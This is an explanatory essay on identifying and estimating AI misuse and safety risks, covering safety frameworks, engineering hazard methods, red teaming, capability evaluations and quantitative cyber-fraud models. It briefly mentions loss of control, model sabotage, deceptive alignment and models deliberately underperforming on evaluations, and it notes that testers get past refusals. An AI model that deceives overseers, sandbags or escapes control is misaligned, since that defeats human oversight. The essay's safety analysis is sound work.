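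The estimate depends heavily on how the provider defines a kind. If the provider sorts the same 2,000 cases into seven broad areas, each area will probably contain many cases, and the estimate falls to zero. If it treats every new script and cover story as its own kind, 1,800 cases might be unique, and the estimate rises to 90 percent. A sensible provider would treat two cases as different kinds when they call for different safeguards. The estimate is then the chance that the next case will need a safeguard nobody has considered.

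Anthropic's March report is the closest thing to a real example, though it covers ordinary uses. Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in an earlier one, and there were far fewer new tasks than in the previous report. Meanwhile, use became more varied, with the ten most common tasks falling from 24 to 19 percent of conversations on Claude.ai. Anthropic matched conversations to a fixed list of tasks from human occupations, so the number of new tasks would fall over time whatever people did. A use that resembles no existing job is either counted under the closest task or left out, so the fall in new tasks doesn't show that the list of uses is nearly complete.

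Nobody outside the companies can make the calculation properly for misuse, because it requires the number of kinds of misuse that occurred only once, and a privacy threshold removes those first. The estimate also gives every case equal weight, so the missing 3 percent could consist of new ways to cheat at homework or include a new route to a biological weapon.

### When the model or the users change

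Both calculations assume that future cases will come from the same mixture as past ones. This assumption is fair for balls in an urn and tolerable for work platforms, but it fails for general-purpose models in several ways.

Use of a model varies with the time of year, so a short sample can mislead. In its June report, Anthropic found that tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the American tax deadline, as on an average day in May. A sample from one week in February would badly understate how common tax questions are at their peak, and presumably also the misuses related to them. Anthropic has since replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling, which deals with this problem but not with changes in the product. If a model gains the ability to make phone calls, even a million earlier conversations without misuse can't be used to set an upper limit on how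 common telephone fraud will be.

Ordinary users change how they use a model, too. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar change in individual histories, from a narrow set of uses towards more sensitive ones such as health and mental health. A provider whose users are mostly new may therefore see little of the misuse that comes with long reliance on the product.

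Adversaries change their behavior in response to the list itself. Suppose the invented provider, which estimated that 3 percent of misuse would be of new kinds, blocks its most common kinds of misuse, which make up 80 of every 100 cases. Half of the people responsible for those 80 give up, and the other half switch to schemes that are not on the list. That leaves 60 cases, made up of the 20 that the provider did not block, about 3 of which were already new, and 40 that are newly so. New kinds now account for 43 of the 60 cases, or about 72 percent. The estimate is too low by a factor of more than twenty because the list was good and the safeguards built on it worked.

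The calculations can still describe one version of a model, with one set of tools, over a short period. A provider that repeats them every month can track the trend. If the share of new kinds of misuse jumps after a release, the list needs review, even if the exact percentage is unreliable.

### The critics and the use of a partial list

Some critics see a more basic problem than sampling. Charles Perrow, who studied the risks of nuclear power, wrote that the plants had not yet had time to "express themselves", and Carey (2025) says the same of general-purpose models in *Regulating Uncertainty*. On this view, "systemic risk" in the AI Act stands in for uncertainty about what the models will do, and the law leaves much of the work of defining the term to the companies that sell them. Carey still considers regulation essential.

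Khutsishvili (2025), in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act*, objects to the definition of risk as a combination of probability and severity. This definition assumes that people can foresee harms and assign probabilities to them, which Khutsishvili argues they cannot do reliably for models that interact with complicated social settings. As a result, regulators may be falsely confident. Khutsishvili would treat categories as provisional and revise them repeatedly, with help from multidisciplinary monitoring bodies.

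The point about probabilities is a serious problem for risk estimation, but a designer can list a hazard without knowing its probability. The point about foresight is a strong objection to a provider offering its list as proof that a model is safe, since neither a million clean conversations nor a long catalogue can show that the list is complete. It is a much weaker objection to keeping a list at all, because Khutsishvili's repeated revision requires a list to revise, and Gipiškis and colleagues present their catalogue as a starting point for finding further risks.

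A safeguard against a listed misuse can also protect against unlisted ones. A machine's emergency stop works whether or not the designer foresaw the reason for pressing it. Suppose a provider foresees only that false invoices could trick a purchasing assistant, and so caps the assistant's spending at 500 euros a day. The cap also limits the loss from any other trick that makes the assistant overspend. But limits on tools, including this cap, do not reduce harm from the model's answers themselves, so omissions from the list matter most for that kind of harm.

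## Methods for finding hazards in frontier models

A provider that starts from types of harm still needs a way to find them and a rule for deciding which to pursue. In the EU, providers of the most capable models can follow the procedure in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code written by independent experts. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are among the signatories listed on the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. These companies also publish their own safety frameworks. AI developers could also borrow methods for finding hazards from engineers in older industries.

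### How the Code of Practice builds a list of risks

Four "specified" risks go on every signatory's list, whatever the model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or powerful decision-makers

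The provider then searches for further risks, first compiling a list under five headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's suggested sources include incident databases, forecasts, reviews of training data, and interviews with experts and lay people. The provider must also consider serious incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models.

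Next, the provider analyses the nature of each risk and where it could come from. The Code lists possible sources: 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning; 10 tendencies, such as inventing information; and 13 features of the model or its setting, such as access to tools.

The provider keeps the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, adds the four specified ones, and writes scenarios for how each could occur. It decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It must complete the process before putting the model on the market, and describe it in a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models.

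Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chat assistant whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. The assistant says yes, although the combination can cause serious bleeding. A provider following the Code could list wrong medical advice under public health, and would find several of its causes among the Code's sources of risk, including invented information and unreliable performance. But the provider would probably drop the risk because, like the schedule for coming off a medicine, it is hard to call specific to advanced models.

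ISO, by contrast, tells machine designers to record every hazard. The Code allows a provider to keep the medical entry in a separate register but does not require one.

The European Commission's Code gives more detail about which sources to consult than about how to identify risks that nobody has reported. Incident databases and literature reviews mostly turn up risks that other people have noticed. Forecasts and interviews can go further, and providers following the Code are expected to consider where current trends in research and adoption would lead. Providers decide for themselves how to identify specific hazards from those trends.

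### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe

All three companies concentrate on a few severe risks, but they divide them differently. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.0, September 2025). *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares the Google DeepMind framework with the Code.

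| Risk area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical and biological, with separate thresholds for known and new weapons | All four CBRN types | All four CBRN types |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Included | Included |
| Manipulation | No separate threshold | Included, but the approach is exploratory | Included |
| Loss of control | AI systems with the wrong goals in high-stakes settings | Included | Included |
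| AI that automates research | Separate threshold | Part of loss of control | Separate threshold |

A company with a gap in the table may still address that risk elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, covers cyberattacks in a separate framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI. It deliberately limits its scaling policy to catastrophic risks and handles other risks through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

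OpenAI is the most explicit about how it selects risks. It tracks a capability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets these criteria. Areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet them become "Research Categories", where the company works on its threat models and tests. OpenAI (2026) still treats this older framework as the foundation of its approach.

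The measurability criterion reverses the order of work in machinery safety, where a designer lists a hazard first and estimates it afterwards, often only in words. A severe danger that nobody knows how to measure could stay in OpenAI's research categories for a long time.

Anthropic's policy leaves more of the explanation to its Risk Reports, which the company has committed to publishing every three to six months. Each report must give the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess and cover at least those in the policy's table. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company revised that table in May, changing the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. This change refined a known category, which is different from searching for missing ones.

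Both companies rely mainly on experts. Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report, and colleagues and usually outside experts comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. OpenAI draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on academics, independent specialists, an industry body and governments. Neither description mentions the lay people whom the Code suggests interviewing. A pharmacist can explain why taking warfarin with ibuprofen is dangerous, but patients may know better why they would ask about ibuprofen without mentioning warfarin.

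OpenAI says it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, but does not describe them. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing to more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. A thousand cases of bleeding, each following a separate conversation with a model, would be a serious public health problem but would not obviously fit that description.

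Many AI companies do not describe how they search for hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' documents against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The median score for risk identification was 16 percent. A company that matched the best practice on every criterion would have scored only 47 percent. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

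These scores measure published commitments, so a company that searches thoroughly but writes little about it would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite and OpenAI's governance framework. Both newer documents describe reporting and review in some detail, but neither contains a step-by-step search for unfamiliar hazards, so the gap that Stelling and colleagues found remains. Companies that want a starting point can use a sample framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR lets anyone reuse the framework, which includes a structured identification process modelled on the Code.

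### Engineering methods applied to one wrong answer

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that most AI risk management standards predate frontier models and concern narrow systems. The older engineering methods are not specific to any technology. Each starts from a different description of the system, so each tends to find different hazards. The question about warfarin and ibuprofen illustrates this difference.

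Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a list of every component or process step, its function, the ways it can fail, and the cause and effect of each failure. Many teams then score each failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three scores. The result is a table of failures ranked by priority.

A medical assistant might first look up the drug in a database. If the database returns an outdated leaflet without the warfarin warning, the model may write a confident answer that omits the warning too. The team would add a row for the outdated leaflet and might check the leaflets' dates automatically.

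FMEA suits the software around a model better than the model itself. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model's internal structure comes from fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, and that its developers have no complete blueprint of its logic. The developers therefore can't list the model's working parts as a pump designer can list a pump's.

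Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) for process plants. The team divides the design into sections, writes down the intended behaviour of each, and looks for deviations from it using guide words: *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*. For a pipe, "more" might suggest too much flow, and the team would then look for causes, consequences and existing safeguards. The team records the possible deviations and the action to take on each.

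Applied to the assistant's answer, the guide word "no" could mean that the answer omits the warning, and "reverse" could mean that it calls a dangerous combination safe. "Part of" could mean that it gives the correct single dose but not the daily maximum, and "other than" could mean that it gives advice about a different medicine with a similar name.

HAZOP's guide words are easy to apply here because the team knows what a good answer about ibuprofen contains. For a general assistant, nobody has written down the intended answer to most questions. HAZOP is therefore more practical for a specific configuration, such as a pharmacy's assistant, than for the model as a whole.

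Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for hazards in how a system is controlled. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it partly to deal with accidents in which every component works as designed. A team using it first lists the losses it wants to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each control action, the team considers four ways it could be unsafe: it is missing when needed, it happens when it should not, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The team then identifies scenarios that could lead to these unsafe actions and constraints that the design has to satisfy.

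In the example, the assistant's advice is the control action, and it is unsafe if the assistant has no information about the warfarin. The patient did not mention the drug and the assistant did not prompt for it, perhaps because the provider had trained it to keep answers short. No component failed, so a team using only FMEA could easily miss this hazard.

A *fault tree* works backwards from one unwanted event to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose the event is that the patient takes both drugs after reading the answer. Four conditions matter:

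- A: the assistant does not know that she takes warfarin
- B: it knows, but overlooks the danger
- C: a filter that checks its answers misses the mistake
- D: she does not check with a pharmacist

The tree then gives

event = D and (A or (B and C)).

Two combinations are enough to cause the event: A with D, or B with C and D. A better filter helps only with the second. Persuading patients to check with a pharmacist helps with both, as long as the pharmacist asks about other medicines.

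An *event tree* runs forwards from the event to a set of possible outcomes, branching on what happens next and on whether each safeguard works. Here the first branch might be whether she notices early signs of bleeding, and the second whether she gets treatment in time. The outcomes range from no lasting harm to death.

A *bow-tie diagram* puts the unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with barriers drawn along the lines between them. For the assistant, the barriers on the left include a follow-up question about other medicines, the filter and the advice to see a pharmacist. The provider has no barrier on the right unless the answer includes the signs of bleeding and advice on when to get help.

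A bow-tie diagram can make barriers look more independent than they are. If the same model writes the answers and checks them, a single error about warfarin can defeat both. Trees and bow-ties also require someone to name the central event first, so they are better for explaining a known hazard than for finding a new one. A team could use HAZOP or STPA to find the event and then draw the tree.

### Published studies of these methods on AI

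OpenAI worked on a hazard analysis for Codex, an early model that wrote computer programs. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) describe it in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. They looked for technical, social, political and economic hazards, and also evaluated how complex an instruction the model could carry out compared with a person.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported an earlier hazard analysis in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced Codex. One of the main hazards was over-reliance, since programmers, particularly beginners, might accept code that looks correct but is not. They also judged that Codex was not yet capable enough to make malware materially easier to develop. An assessment today would still include over-reliance, but the malware judgement would not apply to current models, as Anthropic's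 study of banned accounts shows.

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) interviewed 30 industry practitioners for *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* and asked for their first reactions to FMEA and STPA. The interviews suggested that both methods could structure the practitioners' work on social and ethical risks but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. This is an obstacle when a company releases several versions of a model a year, although a team could keep most of its earlier analysis and update only what has changed.

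In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and other researchers then applied the two methods to a text-to-image model. They examined how developers prepare the model's data and combine it with other models, and how people use it. Many of the hazards they found came from interactions between models, between the product and its users, or between development teams. Testing only the image model would have been unlikely to reveal these hazards.

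In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried STPA on three kinds of AI, from a simple statistical model to a generative one, and found that STPA's main steps needed only a few adaptations.

Together, these studies are good evidence that the methods work on AI products, but much weaker evidence that the methods find more hazards than a capable team would find without them. To test that, researchers could give the same product to several teams, have only some of them use STPA, and compare each team's list of hazards with the incidents that follow.

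### Threat modelling

These engineering methods come from industries where most accidents are unintended. Threat modelling, which security engineers use, starts from a description of possible attackers and produces a set of attack routes, including the points where a model could help the attackers.

How much a model helps depends on the attacker. Anthropic's policy has two weapons thresholds, one concerning people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and the other concerning well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading programmes. A model that explains standard laboratory techniques could greatly help the first group but would add almost nothing for the second.

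The term "threat model" now also covers more than deliberate attackers. Anthropic uses it for any specific way its models might pose a threat, including sabotage by the model itself. The Code instead uses "risk modelling" for mapping how a risk could come about, because "threat modelling" has a narrower meaning in cybersecurity.

Threat modelling in the narrower sense would miss the warfarin case because there is no attacker. An analyst might list a seller of fake cures who plants web pages for the assistant to find, but overlook the patient who asks an honest question and leaves out a fact. Even where there is an attacker, the analysis may stop too early. Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios tend to cover a single area, such as cyberattacks, and usually do not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

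### Red teaming

In red teaming, testers try to make a model produce something harmful. They need access to the model and some idea of what counts as harm, and they record the attempts that succeed. In a directed exercise, the provider might ask them to obtain instructions for a nerve agent. In an open-ended exercise, they look for anything worrying, so this approach is more promising for finding hazards not already listed.

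The Code requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. But the requirement applies at the analysis stage, when the provider examines each risk it has already identified. The provider could therefore meet it by looking only for unexpected behaviour related to cyberattacks and CBRN, without letting anyone explore the model freely. The provider could still add a discovery outside those areas to its list of risks if the testers recognise it as a hazard and report it.

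The hazards testers recognise depend on their background. A security specialist may get past the assistant's refusals within an hour but miss that it gave advice on ibuprofen without asking about other medicines, which a pharmacist would notice at once. Both testers are also rested, paid and looking for faults, so they may not behave as a patient in pain at two in the morning would.

Testing time is also limited. The European Commission's Code gives 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. Working eight hours a day, 20 testers could hold 19,200 ten-minute conversations in that period. If those conversations resembled ordinary use and none produced a harmful answer, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,400, by the rule of three. At a billion conversations a day, that rate would mean roughly 156,000 harmful answers daily.

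Good testers do much better than random sampling because they choose conversations where they expect to find problems. This makes them efficient at finding the kinds of harm they have in mind, but it also means that a clean result is weak evidence about the kinds they did not think of.

### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, the evaluator chooses a set of tasks, the tools the model can use and the scoring rules, then compares the model's score with a threshold or with human performance. For example, a provider might test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in well-protected software without human help.

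Capability evaluations cover only the areas that someone chose to test, and they measure something narrower than risk. Touzet and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk, and a capability score as an input to a risk model rather than its output. The score alone does not show who would use the capability, against whom, or what would have to happen before anyone got hurt.

A model can also score low because the evaluators did not bring out its full capabilities. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models. The Code now calls for evaluators to match the skill of the attackers in the relevant scenario and to guard against models that deliberately underperform.

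OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and techniques may reveal more capabilities later. This is sensible, but OpenAI also uses some evaluations to help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. If a score is only a lower bound, a low score can't rule that out without further assumptions. OpenAI partly deals with this by adding safety margins, and it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold because it could not show otherwise.

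For the medical assistant, the main problem is that a model could answer every question in a pharmacology exam correctly and still give the patient bad advice, because exam questions include the relevant facts and her question left out the warfarin. A higher score might increase the danger if it persuaded more people to skip the pharmacist. An evaluator could test whether the model asks about warfarin when the question omits it, but would first need to identify the hazard, perhaps through STPA.

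### What counts as a hazard in a safety case

Some developers and researchers want to combine the results of these searches in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that recent safety cases for frontier AI use the name but don't follow much of the method.

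Feakins and colleagues' criticism is partly about the word "hazard", which they define as ISO does. They see possible inconsistencies in how writers on frontier AI decide which hazards to include. One influential proposal considers only catastrophes, meaning thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, while another also considers whether a model can help someone make weapons. Feakins and colleagues give the example of a system whose designers specified its goal wrongly. It is unclear whether this becomes a hazardous event only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, only when the system is superintelligent and scheming, or earlier.

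Under that definition, a wrongly specified goal is a hazard from the start, just as a planer's blades are a hazard even when the machine is idle. Severity is part of risk, which the designer estimates later. If the provider uses severity to choose which hazards to list, it has to estimate each harm before recording it, and may never properly estimate the smaller ones.

Supporters of the narrower approach can reasonably answer that a severity threshold sets priorities without redefining anything. A team with a few months before release may have good reason to study biological weapons before flattery. Feakins and colleagues themselves accept that some writers leave out lesser harms to focus. The answer is convincing if the provider records the other hazards and makes someone responsible for them.

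The critique has a similar problem with its own terms. In their case study, Feakins and colleagues use "hazardous events" for both CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. But a CBRN capability is a source of harm that exists whether or not anyone uses it, and the event is someone using it to make a weapon. The difference affects the choice of safeguard, because a developer can try to remove the capability from the model or block the event when it happens.

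Their other main objection is that many of the proposals they examine concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to release, and rely heavily on tests in which the model shows no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft engineers also test their products, but they base their case for safety on decisions made throughout the design. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier work on frontier AI also discusses development, but they think it does so too briefly.

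They recommend hazard logs, which engineers use to track each hazard and the action taken on it. They also want safety work to begin before training. A developer that logs biological weapons as a hazard before training can still consider leaving the most dangerous material out of the training data. If the hazard first appears in a test of the finished model, the developer has to retrain the model or rely on refusals and filters.

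## Estimating the risk of a foreseen misuse

Once a hazard is logged, someone has to judge how much it matters compared with the others. Machine designers do this in risk estimation, the third step of ISO's method, and can usually make a rough estimate that is good enough to act on. Estimating risk is much harder for a general-purpose model, and several research groups have recently tried to quantify it.

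### Severity and the parts of probability

ISO's 2025 draft divides risk into severity and probability. Severity can range from slight injury to death, and the designer also considers whether a single event could hurt several people. Probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how likely a hazardous event is, and whether a person can still avoid or limit the harm. For example, a person is more likely to escape a slow, visible movement than a sudden, unexpected one.

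Take a planer whose access door has no interlock, so the blades can keep turning while the door is open. The figures here are invented:

- **Exposure:** a worker opens the door five times a day, 200 days a year, to clear wood chips. That makes 1,000 openings a year.
- **Hazardous event:** in one opening out of 100, the worker reaches in while the blades are still turning. That happens 10 times a year.
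- **Avoidance:** in 99 of 100 such cases, the worker notices and pulls back in time.

The result is 0.1 injuries a year for each planer, or one every ten years. For severity, ISO has the designer consider the most severe harm that can realistically occur, even if its probability is not high. The designer therefore bases the estimate on lost fingers, although grazed knuckles may be more common.

If an interlock makes the hazardous event happen in only one opening in 10,000, the estimate falls to one injury every thousand years. The designer does not need exact figures to see that the interlock is worth fitting. A maker with 500 of the unguarded planers in use would expect 50 injuries a year, and if that estimate were ten times too high, there would still be five. A verbal estimate, such as "serious injury, daily exposure, hard to avoid", would lead to the same decision. This is why ISO accepts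 qualitative estimates and prefers designers to focus on reducing risk.

### The same elements applied to a model

Severity is harder to grade for a model than for a machine because one fault can harm many people in separate events. A provider that grades each event separately will miss the total harm.

"Most severe realistic harm" also needs a stricter reading for AI models. A planer can only injure people within reach of its blades or the material they throw out, but an assessor can link almost any misuse of a model to a catastrophe by adding enough steps. A provider could require evidence for each step, from past events or from tests. A computer worm that causes billions of dollars of damage would count as realistic, because worms have already done so.

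**Exposure** can involve so many people that even a very rare misuse happens often. On a planer, an event with a one in ten million chance per use would probably never happen. But suppose an assistant has a billion conversations a day, and in one out of ten million a patient on warfarin asks about painkillers without mentioning the warfarin. That is 100 conversations a day, or 36,500 a year. If the assistant fails to warn a tenth of these patients, and one in a hundred of those has a serious bleed, about 37 people a year are badly hurt.

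Counting users does not measure exposure to fraud, since its targets may never have used the assistant.

The probability of the **hazardous event** is hardest to estimate when the event is a deliberate attack, because attackers respond to defences. Suppose banks introduce a check that halves the success rate of an investment scam. A gang that pays people to write every message may stop because the scam no longer covers its costs. A gang whose messages cost almost nothing can send twice as many and steal as much as before. The check could therefore prevent all of the harm or none of it, and assessors cannot tell which from the number of scams last year.

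**Avoidance** depends partly on whether people recognise the danger. Fraud is harder to recognise than the danger of a planer's blades because the fraudster tries to hide it. Harm that develops slowly usually gives people more time to escape, but in a romance scam the weeks of conversation build the victim's trust.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports a seven-day controlled experiment on this kind of trust, in which participants talked to either a human or an agent built on a language model. They trusted the agent more, and 46 percent complied with its request, compared with 18 percent for the human's. These results suggest that a model can make the harm harder to avoid, but they are not success rates for real fraud, because complying with a request in an experiment is a much smaller step than sending savings to a stranger.

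### A formula for added harm

People committed fraud long before language models, so a provider needs to estimate how much harm its model adds. A simple formula is

added harm = actors × share who try × (success rate with the model − success rate without it) × harm per success.

Suppose 50,000 people could run an investment scam and 10 percent of them try it in a given year, each on one person. Their success rate is 5 percent without the model and 8 percent with it.

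For the harm per success, Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives a rough guide. The FBI received 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The formula then gives

50,000 × 0.10 × (0.08 − 0.05) × $40,000 = $6 million a year.

In the table, one input varies at a time while the others stay at their central values. The highest figure for harm per success, about $118,000, is the average loss per complaint for investment fraud alone. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists $8.6 billion in investment fraud losses for 2025, and Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports 72,984 investment scam complaints. The other ranges are invented.

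| Input | Central value | Range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 50,000 | 25,000 to 100,000 | $3 million to $12 million |
| Share who try | 10% | 2% to 20% | $1.2 million to $12 million |
| Gain in success rate | 3 points | 0.5 to 10 points | $1 million to $20 million |
| Harm per success | $40,000 | $10,000 to $118,000 | $1.5 million to $17.7 million |

The gain in success rate has the greatest effect on the estimate of added harm, both because it has the widest range and because it is the difference between two uncertain numbers. If the number of actors is 20 percent higher, the added harm is also 20 percent higher, but if the success rate with the model is 20 percent higher, at 9.6 percent instead of 8, the gain rises from 3 percentage points to 4.6 and the added harm rises by 53 percent. An assessor therefore needs accurate figures for both success rates, which are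 hard to obtain because criminals do not publish them.

The added harm ranges from $25,000 a year with every input at its lowest value to $236 million a year with every input at its highest, which is more than 9,000 times as much.

The simple formula also leaves out changes in the number of attempts. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a more general version, which calculates the total harm with AI and subtracts the total without it. If the model lets each fraudster approach five victims instead of one, the calculation becomes

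(50,000 × 0.10 × 5 × 0.08 × $40,000) − (50,000 × 0.10 × 1 × 0.05 × $40,000) = $70 million.

This is almost twelve times the original result. For a scam that people used to run by typing each message, the number of attempts may matter more than how much the messages improve.

The FBI's $893 million includes the full loss from each fraud, even if the fraudster would have succeeded without AI, so it is not an estimate of added harm. It also leaves out unreported and unrecognised cases, and the FBI says the figure may be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*.

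### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

The most detailed public attempt to estimate such inputs comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

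Each of the nine models multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The team first estimated these for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment, the estimate was

10 groups × 200 attacks × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million a year.

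The 6.4 percent is itself the product of the estimated chances of success at each step of the attack. An attacker has to get into the network, move between computers, collect the data, encrypt it and so on. The team put the chance of moving through the network at 65 percent, for example, and of collecting the data at 90 percent. Because the attack fails if any necessary step fails, it usually fails even when most steps are likely to succeed.

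The team also checked the estimate against ransom payments counted by the analysis firm Chainalysis. They extended the groups' ransom income to everyone thought to work in this business, which gave about $600 million a year, while Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The two totals are reasonably close for figures of this kind, but the comparison tests only ransom income, not the much larger cost of recovery.

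#### From benchmark scores to probabilities

The team used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts, in effect, how likely an attacker would be to complete a given step with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

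The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay between them. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again on their own. This is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing each other's arguments. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

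That was only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert reviewed the answers. A computer then drew random values from the ranges many thousands of times and multiplied each set together, producing a distribution of possible losses instead of a single figure.

#### Results and spread

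In seven of the nine risk models, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage, with the largest increase for phishing. No single factor explained the increases across all nine. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because the simulated experts expected police attention and a lack of infrastructure to limit attackers. This is some evidence against the fivefold increase in the fraud example, though it comes from a language model's reasoning rather than observed attacks.

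Expected damage fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to a side effect of their method. The simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those used for a world without AI, and removing the extreme values lowered the average. A provider would therefore be wrong to read the result as good news about espionage.

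The ranges were wide. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attacking groups ran from about 4 to 58, even after excluding the most extreme 5 percent at each end. Their estimates of the chance of getting into a network ran from 18 to 93 percent.

Human and simulated experts mostly agreed on probabilities, differing by under 6 percent on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large. Eight of the nine risk models use only the simulated estimates, so they may understate the risk. The humans were not always careful either. One apparently overlooked the starting figure without AI and gave a value three times lower.

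Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The numbers are also out of date, since their "state of the art" was a model that solved 55 percent of Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because the best models solved about 93 percent of it.

### Two estimates of larger losses

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by the research organisation GovAI, considers a rarer and more destructive event, an attack by a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself). GovAI asked a small group of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop the rare kind of exploit that such worms need. In this scenario, their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly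 tripled. Their estimate of expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

The expected loss from an event like this can mislead. A 5 percent chance of losing $10 billion has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $500 million, but an insurer or a government would prepare for them differently. ISO's rule about the most severe realistic harm helps because it makes the assessor consider the $10 billion loss itself.

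Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add $67.9 billion a year to the total harm from cyber misuse. They present this figure as an illustration based on their own assumptions. It starts from an estimate of $500 billion for global cybercrime, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The result scales with that starting estimate, so varying it alone across its range would give about $14 billion to $136 billion.

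The $67.9 billion figure also does not account for any help that AI gives defenders. About 73 percent of that amount comes from simple attacks such as phishing, against which defensive AI is probably most advanced. If defenders prevented three-quarters of that part, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

### Why a capability score is not a risk estimate

In these calculations, a capability score is only one input, as Touzet and colleagues argue it should be. A model that can easily break into test networks adds little misuse risk if only a dozen trusted employees can use it. The risk rises if the provider opens the model to the public, even though its score stays the same.

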